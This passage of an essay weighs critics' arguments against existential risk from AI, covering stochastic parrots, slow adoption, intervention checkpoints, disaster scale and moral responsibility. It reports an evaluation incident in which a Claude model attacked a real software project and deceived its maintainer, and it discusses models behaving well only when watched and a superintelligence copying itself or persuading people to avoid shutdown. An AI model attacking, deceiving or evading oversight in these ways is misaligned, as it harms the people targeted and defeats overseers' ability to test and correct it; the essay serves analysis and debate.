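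To reach a conclusion about existential risk, the argument needs the further premise that a system that understands nothing cannot plan or deceive well enough to endanger everybody. The 2021 paper doesn't contain this premise, but Hanna and Bender relied on something like it two years later, when they dismissed rogue machines as fantasy.

Bender accepts that chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but still holds that they only manipulate linguistic form. She thinks claims about "reasoning" lack support, because people infer reasoning from scores on a limited set of tests without a theory of how the system gets those scores. She suggests instead that the machine models which words tend to follow which, and that the people testing it read reasoning into the result.

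That explanation is plausible when a human reader is the judge, but much less so when the judge is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient algebraic calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The models couldn't have copied a proof that nobody had found, and the proofs are correct whether or not a reader imagines a mind behind them.

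Many mathematicians dislike what AI is doing to their field, but their complaints mostly assume that it can do mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, called this "industrial pollution". In their view, a proof joins mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and mathematicians don't have enough attention for so many at once. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, has little patience with nostalgia for a mathematics of shared understanding, because the profession has always rewarded whoever proved a theorem first. But Zibrowius also describes colleagues' disgust at companies that publish verified papers nobody on the team can explain. This may be bad for mathematics, but it is no reason to worry less about AI risk, since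 people who fear advanced AI are worried precisely about machines that can do things their makers don't understand.

Mathematics could be a special case, because a program can check the answers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on messier work, using real paid freelance projects, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

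The same figure means that the model fell short on more than half of the projects. The charge of unreliability has lasted better than the rest of the older criticism. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models a great deal in research, finds that they "still need considerable supervision". Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models to look for mistakes, then reads it critically as well. Idrissi doesn't treat agreement among the models as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors aren't independent, a problem Perrow would have recognised as a common-cause failure.

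Unreliability is only partly reassuring, because it makes a machine less likely to carry out a long secret plan but also makes accidents more likely, as the sepsis tool showed on a small scale.

People use "stochastic parrot" to make several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is wrong on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the debate continues because nobody defined the phrase clearly. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) adds that next-word prediction is one stage of training, and that the phrase dates from a time when developers had barely begun to train models further for specific tasks.

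Some sympathetic writers have also revised their views. Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and artist, wrote in *on flocks* that he was "stepping back" from the parrot description for agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks through many steps. He had been looking at a diagram of how the agents in Anthropic's programming tool work together, and he prefers the term "stochastic flocks". In a separate close reading of the 2021 paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested".

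The argument's weak premise is that a system must understand language to be dangerous. Bender may be right that a language model means nothing by its words, but a chess program doesn't know what a king is either, and it still beats every human player. The case for existential risk depends on what a system can do, and the evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that language models can do difficult intellectual work. But completing a proof or a freelance project doesn't show that a machine has lasting aims of its own, because someone else set the task. Critics can still say that nobody has demonstrated the agentic account, but they can no longer dismiss it on the ground that the machines are too limited to do serious work.

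Someone who decided in 2021 that language models were too weak to threaten humanity had respectable evidence, but anyone who makes the same judgement in late 2026 needs other support. Bender's theory of meaning gives her grounds to discount good test scores, but it is little help in determining what a machine can do.

### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor have a sturdier argument, because it doesn't require AI to be bad at things. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, maintain that it would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own capabilities. Combined with the fuller version in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the argument goes like this:

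1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before a new capability has large effects on society, companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work. This takes decades, and dangerous uses spread especially slowly.
3. Organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a badly behaved system will fail while little is at stake.
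4. Many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, in laws, access controls and human oversight, and the system cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

If all this is true, people will have both the time and the means to stay in control.

The historical evidence for slow adoption is good. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. More recently, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

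To support the claim about badly behaved systems, Narayanan and Kapoor rework the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put a machine that behaved this way in charge of a factory, let alone the world's resources.

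Economic developments have largely matched the critics' expectations. In December 2026, more than three years after the extinction statement, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16 per cent of US employees said they used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

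These figures are evidence against sudden economic upheaval. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because an average is a poor guide to what the boldest users do. The Census figure for computing and publishing firms is above 60 per cent, and one organisation that trusts a dangerous system too early might be enough to cause a disaster.

Deception is a more serious difficulty, because a system that behaves well only while people are watching could pass every low-stakes trial and then fail when the stakes were much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it, and they can also examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help. These methods may be enough, but the argument depends heavily on that,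 since a good record in minor work is reassuring only if it predicts behaviour in major work.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) gave an unusually direct test of these ideas in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its October account of a July evaluation. The institute ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

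The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers about right and wrong would have misjudged what it would do.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this episode as support for their view. A system misbehaved during a test, people found out and investigated, and newer Claude models attacked less often. But the model reached a real project from inside an evaluation, which counts against the premise that harm comes only with deployment. The external limits on its power were weak then because people whose job is safety had loosened them. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate doesn't show how they would behave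 when they didn't detect a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes the field in which a single failure could kill the most people. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but didn't race in the same way to build nuclear power stations, whose accidents mainly hurt people nearby. Their reassurance covers civilian AI, the equivalent of power stations, but not military failures like the nuclear false alarms that Perrow described.

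They also concede a civilian exception. Normally the market or a regulator punishes a careless company, but a company could become so large that it might "take down civilization with it" before that happens. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They want policy to prevent such concentration. Perrow would agree, but a policy recommendation isn't evidence that the danger is small.

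### Attackers who need not wait

Slow adoption offers even less protection against people who want to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's effects on jobs but is much more worried about safety. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply that questions about jobs and safety rest on different arguments. An attacker doesn't have to buy products, reorganise departments or satisfy regulators, as a company that wants to replace its accountants does.

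Critics argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security, they expect it to help defenders more. Tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make those harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material.

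Their general remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few actors, because the techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that restrictions could give defenders some time, but that a society that relied on them would be very vulnerable once the restrictions failed.

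This programme is serious, but it does not yet justify confidence. They recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They say that schools, hospitals and power grids are still under-defended, and they call the US government's efforts at resilience "underwhelming". Their case for safety therefore relies on defences that, by their own account, institutions mostly haven't built. The 2025 guide is similarly ambiguous. It says the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, which combines a claim that the limits exist with a claim that they ought to, and only existing limits reduce the risk.

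Misuse would not necessarily lead to extinction. An attack can kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the best defences against an AI-assisted pathogen are the same as those against any other. But their best-supported point, that AI is adopted slowly, gives almost no reason to worry less about misuse.

### Many chances to intervene

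Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the Checkpoints argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, July 2023). They suppose for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They still think that human extinction caused by such a machine is "extremely unlikely", though "not an impossibility".

The four authors work on AI, neuroscience and mathematics, and none is an STS scholar. Three are at universities in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. This slightly favours the simplest explanation for the critics' scepticism, because people without a background in sociotechnical research evidently share it.

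These critics begin by arguing that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment, and that superior intelligence was not the key factor. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

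An AI system would have trouble with each of these. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so killing them would also disable it unless machines already ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. It can't hunt people unless it controls weapons of mass destruction. It can't ruin the climate through its own growth unless people keep building data centres for it. Richards and colleagues call such steps checkpoints, because people would notice them in advance and could refuse to take them.

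Swoboda and colleagues turned this into a formal argument. Its first premise is that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several distinct checkpoints, including people building it, giving it control of resources or weapons, and losing the ability to shut it down. The second is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they meet. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe. On this reconstruction, concluding that extinction is very unlikely requires the further premise that people will use that ability.

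Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists to be weak. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, persuade people to help it, and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at the head of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that by then the AI might be so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause chaos.

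This reply is weaker than it looks because it defines a superintelligence as something that far exceeds people in virtually every domain, and then credits it with whatever ability the next obstacle requires. Great skill at planning doesn't by itself produce a chip factory. Persuasion is probably the most important ability in dispute, because a machine that could talk people into anything wouldn't need robots. Richards and colleagues think that society can train people to resist manipulation, much as it trains them to spot fraudulent emails. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also point out that one well-known test asked participants to give up only a £20 bonus that they would have given to charity. The test is therefore poor evidence about whether a machine could talk an engineer into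 sabotaging a power station.

The reply about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine at all, is better and largely sociological. For that checkpoint to work, people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous, and then everyone able to build it would have to hold back. Swoboda and colleagues note that developers often can't predict which abilities a new model will have, and that competition gives companies a motive to play down the risks. No leading laboratory adopted the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for.

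The chance of disaster depends heavily on whether a single cause can defeat every checkpoint. To use invented numbers, suppose there are five checkpoints and a one-in-five chance that people fail at each. If the failures are independent, the chance of failing at all five is one in 3,125, which is low enough to justify a good deal of calm. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that a single cause, such as a race between rival companies or countries, defeats all five together, the total chance of disaster rises to just over one in ten.

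Perrow objected to backups for the same reason. Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch raises another doubt, because the people responsible had a defensible reason for passing each checkpoint. Many critics admire these sociologists, whose work gives some of the best reasons to distrust the Checkpoints argument. Critics who accept their finding that organisations explain away warning signs can't assume that organisations will stop at the checkpoints this argument relies on.

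### "Very unlikely" and "not shown"

These arguments work best against the more confident versions of the agentic account, in which intelligence alone is enough for an AI to kill everyone. The Checkpoints argument gives good reason to doubt that a clever program could do this straight from a laboratory, because a great deal of machinery would have to exist first. The unreliability of current models makes it harder to believe that an AI could carry out a long scheme without mistakes. The evidence on adoption also gives good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly transform the whole economy.

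But the best of these arguments is about the typical outcome, so it doesn't show that the worst outcomes are "very unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A person could agree with them about the median and still see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, just as a homeowner can expect the house to survive the year and still insure it against fire. They also decline to say what happens after the period they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than when they wrote. When they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", they mean that the true risk might be zero, which doesn't show that it is small.

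The critics' arguments are strongest against the idea that a machine could take over by itself. They give less reason to doubt that a state or terrorist group could use AI to make weapons, and hardly any reason to doubt that a tyranny could use AI to make itself permanent, which would count as existential on Ord's definition.

The remaining reasons support the conclusion that existential risk from AI has not been shown. That still challenges anyone who treats extinction as the default result of building capable machines. If a critic says only that the case for existential risk is incomplete, these reasons are adequate, and there is no need to look for others. But they don't justify calling extinction a fantasy or giving it a negligible chance, so a critic who does either must get the extra confidence from somewhere else.

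## Whether theories built on case studies can reach extinction

Some of the critics' extra confidence that AI won't cause extinction may come from the case studies they rely on. Perrow's theory of normal accidents, like Vaughan's study of Challenger, grew out of disasters that ended, so investigators could visit the site, interview the people who had been in the control room and read the memos. Human extinction would require failure without recovery in every inhabited place, and no case in this literature comes close to that. The theories therefore give no grounds for predicting extinction, and it would be odd for scholars who learned from them to predict it.

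This explanation depends on a scale ceiling, the largest disaster that a theory's evidence or mechanism can support a claim about. The explanation is attractive because it accuses nobody of bad faith, but a theory's scale ceiling gives no reason to think that larger disasters can't happen. A scholar who reaches the limit of a method should say that the method can't settle the question. Calling extinction risk a "fantasy", as Hanna and Bender do, is a much stronger claim.

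### Missing evidence and missing mechanisms

A theory built on case studies can be limited by a lack of cases. Nobody can study a past human extinction, since nobody would be left to do it. Kemp (2023) points out in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that the nearest substitutes are the fall of states and empires and the disappearance of other hominid species. The lack of direct evidence applies equally to people who expect extinction and people who dismiss it. It also makes a long run of survival less reassuring than it seems. UNIDIR illustrates this with the story of a turkey that grows more certain of human kindness with every meal, until it is killed the day before Thanksgiving.

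Researchers can sometimes make up for a lack of evidence if they understand the mechanism. No asteroid has wiped out a human society, but astronomers can estimate what a large one would do because the same physics applies to asteroids of every size.

The limit on harm can also come from the disaster itself. Chlorine disperses, a fire uses up its fuel, and other power stations keep running after a reactor is ruined. Ambulances arrive from unaffected towns. If every failure in a complex system ends on its own or is contained, that is evidence against extinction. A critic needs a limit of this kind to deny the danger, because missing evidence justifies only doubt.

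Whether failures stay contained depends mainly on whether places fail separately or together, and a small calculation shows how much.

### Twenty regions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world consists of twenty regions and each has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing this century. If each region's fate is independent of the others, the chance that all twenty collapse is 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, which is small enough to ignore.

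Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a common cause, an event that strikes every region at once and gives each a 95 per cent chance of collapse. If the event happens, the chance that all twenty collapse is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. The chance that the event happens and all twenty collapse is therefore about 0.36 per cent, or one in 280. Independent collapses add almost nothing to this figure.

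Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumptions | Chance that every region collapses |
|---|---|
| 20 regions, independent, 10% each | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 20 regions, independent, 50% each | About one in a million |
| 20 regions, plus a 1% common cause that fells each with 95% probability | About 0.36% |
| The same, but the common cause fells each with 80% probability | About 0.012% |
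| 200 regions, plus a 1% common cause that fells each with 95% probability | About 0.000035% |

Making every region five times as fragile still leaves the overall probability at one in a million. A rare cause of failure shared by all the regions raises it far more. The result then depends heavily on how thorough its effects are and how many separate regions must fail.

A global collapse might also be temporary. If there is a 90 per cent chance that people recover somewhere, the chance of a permanent global collapse falls to about 0.036 per cent, or one in 2,800. A permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but not extinction, because people could go on farming indefinitely.

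The scale argument is sound against someone who predicts extinction by adding up local accidents, since no plausible number of them would cause it. It fails if something links the places where accidents happen. Perrow knew about common causes of failure inside a plant, and when he wrote about Windows, he worried about one that could affect a whole country. But a study of one plant, however good, can't show whether the whole world has a common cause of failure.

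### What has to be added to a collapse

Researchers who study societal collapse use the term for something much milder than extinction. Roman's *Theories and Models* adopts the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can lose its government, its trade and most of its cities in such a collapse, and its people can still have descendants.

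The most direct reply to the scale argument is *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), by Liu, Lauta and Maas, who write from the perspective of law and policy. They treat risk as the product of a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a disaster only where buildings are weak enough to fall (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). In their view, most research on existential risk has searched for hazards so large, such as a runaway superintelligence, that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. They accept that such a hazard would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe but deny that it is necessary, because a minor shock might cause one if societies were vulnerable enough.

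Liu and colleagues count normal accidents among these vulnerabilities, along with security flaws in processors used around the world, electricity grids so centralised that a solar flare could disable them, and farmers worldwide growing the same few strains of staple crops. Any of these could be the common cause in the twenty-region example. Liu and colleagues also argue that history may mislead because past collapses were limited partly by the separation between civilisations, which have now merged into one. On this view, the ceiling that scholars found in the historical record did exist for past societies, but globalisation has raised it.

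That is a good reason not to assume that future disasters will be contained as past ones were, but it doesn't establish how much worse they could now be. Liu and colleagues provide a classification. They don't estimate how often a small shock would spread through the whole system, or trace a path from the failure of grids and harvests to the death of the last survivors. They don't strictly need to trace that path, because Bostrom's definition, which they use, doesn't require extinction. Two years later, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020) used Covid-19 to test and refine their model. The pandemic exposed weak international institutions, but it reached nearly every country without bringing down the global system. It is therefore better evidence for shared exposure than for the claim that a modest hazard can end civilisation.

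Archaeology gives firmer support to the claim about vulnerability. Kemp describes two similar droughts at Caracol, a Mayan city-state. The city came through the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The difference seems to be that war and inequality had already divided Caracol by the second drought. Kemp says that "no single hazard is an existential risk", and illustrates this with a scenario set in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C and a NATO programme is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nuclear war breaks out. The smoke first chills the planet, but temperatures then soar within decades because nobody is left to run the spraying. Migrating animals bring new diseases, and an altered smallpox virus escapes from an evacuated laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild the industries they need because the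 easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

Kemp rightly calls this speculative, and a story with that many steps usually has a low probability. But one can't multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, because the war causes much of what follows by stopping the spraying, emptying the laboratory and ruining the industries.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, show more exactly what a theory of accidents leaves out. They write the probability of extinction from a given danger as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Perrow and Vaughan say a lot about c, and Liu and colleagues are mostly concerned with g. The last term,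 e, depends on how a disaster could reach people on submarines, on remote islands and in villages that barely trade with anyone.

A disaster could kill everyone in only a few ways. The cause might be everywhere, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere. People might carry it with them, as they carry a virus with a long incubation period. It might ruin the environment that people need to grow food, or destroy some ability that humanity needs in the long run, so that a later disaster kills the survivors. Otherwise, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue, a disaster would reach everybody only by extraordinary chance, unless some agent was deliberately hunting for survivors. The agent could be a group of people or a machine.

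This may be the best argument for the scale explanation. Sociologists of disaster took pride in explaining harm without a villain. But a villain, human or artificial, is one of the few things that would keep causing harm after the survivors had scattered. A scholar who has learned to explain disasters without agents has therefore excluded one of the main routes to extinction before looking at any evidence about AI. Leaving agents out is reasonable when studying an accident at a power station, which nobody wanted, but it doesn't show that no such agent could exist.

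In 2020, with funding from the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out, and thought they would be very hard to wipe out. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.99 per cent of humanity and left 800,000 people with damaged infrastructure and a temporarily colder climate, she judged extinction within about a generation "fairly unlikely", because survivors could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm and fish. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

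Survivors of a catastrophe might lack the skills to stay alive. The Franklin expedition's more than one hundred well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already, and that many of them would know how to survive.

Rodriguez's arithmetic resembles the twenty-region example. If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be about one in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each facing the same odds, that chance would be 45 per cent. Rodriguez assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that the calculation underestimates the danger to the extent that they aren't.

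She also has a reason for thinking that they would mostly be independent, and it counts against the argument of Liu and colleagues. A merged civilisation can fail as a whole because its parts depend on the same grids, ports and suppliers. But these connections are among the first things the collapse destroys, and once they are gone, a failure in Peru can't spread to Mongolia. A failure that spreads through infrastructure therefore has a ceiling of the second kind, set by its own mechanism, somewhere below extinction. This limit doesn't apply to a changed climate, a disease that survivors already carry, or an enemy that is still looking for them.

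Sociotechnical scholars therefore have good reason to say that their theories alone don't lead to extinction. They have much less reason to stop at the regional disasters in their case studies, because a tightly connected world could suffer a far larger collapse and might never recover. These arguments don't apply to a permanent tyranny.

### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied accident theory to nuclear weapons, a much larger danger than a power station. He used formerly classified archives to examine how the United States had handled its weapons, and whether Perrow or the more optimistic high reliability school predicted the record better.

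Sagan compared what the two schools expected of organisations. The optimists expected them to put safety first, to make reliable systems from unreliable parts by duplicating them, and to learn by trial and error. Followers of Perrow expected safety to compete with other goals, duplication to backfire, and blame-avoidance and faulty reporting to badly impair learning. Sagan found that the American nuclear command fitted the view of Perrow's followers. He concluded that an accident could start a war that no leader had decided to fight, and that people who expect the weapons to be safe indefinitely should have to prove it, without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

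The nuclear safety record was imperfect. In 1961 a B-52 bomber dropped two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and only a low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety device had failed. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool down a missile silo, and it pierced the missile's skin. The fuel leak led to an explosion, but the warhead didn't detonate. UNIDIR recounts both accidents and reproduces a list of thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states came near to using nuclear weapons, including one in 1995 when Russia mistook a research rocket for a missile.

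None of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, so an optimist can count each as a success for the safeguards. That argument is stronger for Goldsboro, where one switch worked, than for the arsenal as a whole, because governments deliberately keep some of the danger. Weapons kept ready for quick launch are harder to protect against being launched by mistake. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that if the chance of nuclear weapons going off were zero, "they would not deter anybody".

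Sagan had no accidental nuclear war to study, just as nobody has a human extinction to study. He combined a theory based on accidents of limited scale with a series of near misses and an inventory of what the nuclear weapons system contained. The theory explained how an accident could happen, and the number of warheads determined how much damage it could do. Scholars who work from case studies can therefore say something about disasters larger than their cases.

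Sagan didn't conclude that humanity would go extinct, however. Kemp cites estimates that a full-scale nuclear war could cause more than five billion casualties, which would still leave billions alive. Showing that everyone would die requires claims about smoke, sunlight, harvests and recovery that no scholar of organisations can supply. Sagan's practical advice doesn't depend on those claims. In *On the Brink*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he argued that no sensible nuclear policy requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on hair-trigger alert.

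A sociotechnical scholar could do the same for AI, given a source of destructive power equivalent to the warheads. Finding one is fairly easy when an AI system has a role in launching missiles or handling pathogens, because the danger then depends mostly on the size of the arsenal or the virulence of the pathogen. It is much harder for the agentic account, in which the destructive power is supposed to come from the machine's own abilities. A critic can reasonably object that nobody has an inventory of those abilities, but this objection concerns the evidence on AI, and a physicist or an economist could raise it just as well as a sociologist.

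### What the critics say about climate and nuclear war

If critics stopped short because case studies cannot support conclusions about extinction, they would be just as reserved about other dangers of the same size. They would say that they cannot learn from studying institutions whether climate change or nuclear war could end humanity, and they would be as impatient with campaigners who call the climate crisis existential as they are with AI researchers who say the same of AI.

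Gebru is willing to call climate change existential, as her question to Elon Musk showed, but not AI. Whittaker also treats climate disaster as an existential threat, though to particular peoples rather than the whole species. Richards and colleagues accept that people could misuse AI to cause "massive death", and they name climate change, nuclear war and pandemics among the more pressing matters from which talk of AI extinction might distract us. They don't claim that any of these would kill everybody, but they show none of the hesitation about very large disasters that we would expect if scale explained why they stop short of existential conclusions about AI.

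Suchman's history is especially hard to reconcile with the scale explanation, because she has the best claim of all the critics to work from close studies of particular workplaces. In an autobiographical note published by the University of York, she writes that she was a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and sat on its board from 1982 to 1990. According to Finn and DuPont, the group began in 1981 among computer scientists "concerned about nuclear destruction". Its members read military planning documents and argued that computers couldn't do what the planners wanted. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) asked how far society should depend on computers, and thought the question was most urgent for nuclear command and control.

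Joining such a group shows that a scholar of small, concrete settings could spend years on a danger to whole civilisations without seeing a conflict with her methods, though it doesn't commit her to the view that nuclear war would end humanity. The group's members thought that computers were less capable than their promoters claimed, and this made them more afraid, because an unreliable machine might start a war. Many of today's AI critics begin with the same doubts about the technology but end up less worried about catastrophe.

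Bender and Hanna offer less evidence on this question. In Scientific American they contrasted wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity", which compares some harms of AI with another rather than comparing AI with other large dangers. Their position hasn't softened since. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode from May, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, and the episode's description refers to his "descent into doomerism". Modesty about their methods is unlikely to explain this ridicule.

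People can treat AI and nuclear weapons differently without a background in sociology. James Lewis, a policy analyst who expects automation to create wealth and leisure, does so in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Lewis calls the idea that AI threatens the human race nonsense and describes nuclear weapons as the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. The catastrophe Lewis has in mind is a war that kills hundreds of millions of people and destroys entire economies, but falls well short of extinction.

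A defender of the scale explanation could answer that climate change and nuclear war are different because natural scientists can estimate how large the harm could be. Physicists can model the atmosphere, so a sociologist can use their results and add an account of why institutions fail to act. There is no comparable model for AI. This distinction is sensible and probably describes how some critics think. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to stating it when they accept physical models of asteroid impacts but reject guesses about AI.

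The science these critics borrow doesn't show that climate change could cause extinction either. Kemp thinks climate and ecological crises are among the most worrying dangers, given their part in past mass extinctions, but concludes that nobody knows whether they could end humanity, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause. If "existential" means extinction, a critic who applies it to climate change has already gone beyond what the evidence can establish. If it means a permanent disaster that leaves survivors, climate change may well qualify, but so might an AI-assisted tyranny or a collapse that AI helped to cause, and neither requires anyone to show that a disaster could kill everyone. On both meanings, these critics apply a limit to AI that they don't apply to climate change, so the size of the disaster can't explain why they treat the two differently.

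## Keeping responsibility with people and not machines

Critics who take climate change and nuclear war seriously, but not extinction by AI, may be responding to a difference in who is to blame. People blame climate change on oil companies, governments and consumers, because the atmosphere is not an agent. In the agentic account of AI catastrophe, the main culprit is a machine, and many sociotechnical critics object to explanations of that kind in any context.

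Sociotechnical critics hold that people and organisations are responsible for what machines do, and that an explanation of a harm is incomplete until it includes them. This view is partly moral, since nobody can punish a machine or make it compensate its victims. It also comes from research on accidents, where scholars have often found that the public blamed the wrong party.

### The pilots of Flight 447

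Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person in an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so control passed to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them pulled back on the stick, and the plane began to stall.

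A pilot gets out of a stall by lowering the nose. But the plane was soon tilted so steeply against the oncoming air that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became plausible again and the warning came back, which made lowering the nose seem like a mistake. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

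French investigators described a combination of causes, including how the plane's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. When an earlier model from the same family appeared in 1986, an aviation expert promised it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish objects that the designers had moved much of the control into the software while the law and the public left responsibility with the pilot. She notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't oppose it.

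In Elish's cases, the public already blames people rather than the machine, so the slogan "blame people, not machines" would not correct the mistake. The agentic account of AI makes the opposite mistake by putting the machine in the foreground. Both mistakes can let the manufacturer escape attention. Keeping responsibility with people therefore means blaming the right people, who are usually some distance from the accident and have more money than the person nearest to it.

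### One word for many techniques

Lucy Suchman's objection starts with the word "AI". In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks how AI came to seem like a single thing when people disagree so much about it. In passages that Downes quotes, she reads the term as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets, and describes a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters".

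A hospital's sepsis predictor, a chatbot and a program that picks bombing targets have different makers and buyers, and they fail in different ways. When all three are called "AI", people can say that AI is advancing, or that it may turn on us, without saying which company did what. Critics who warn that AI might destroy humanity also assume, as salesmen do, that AI is a single thing with powers of its own.

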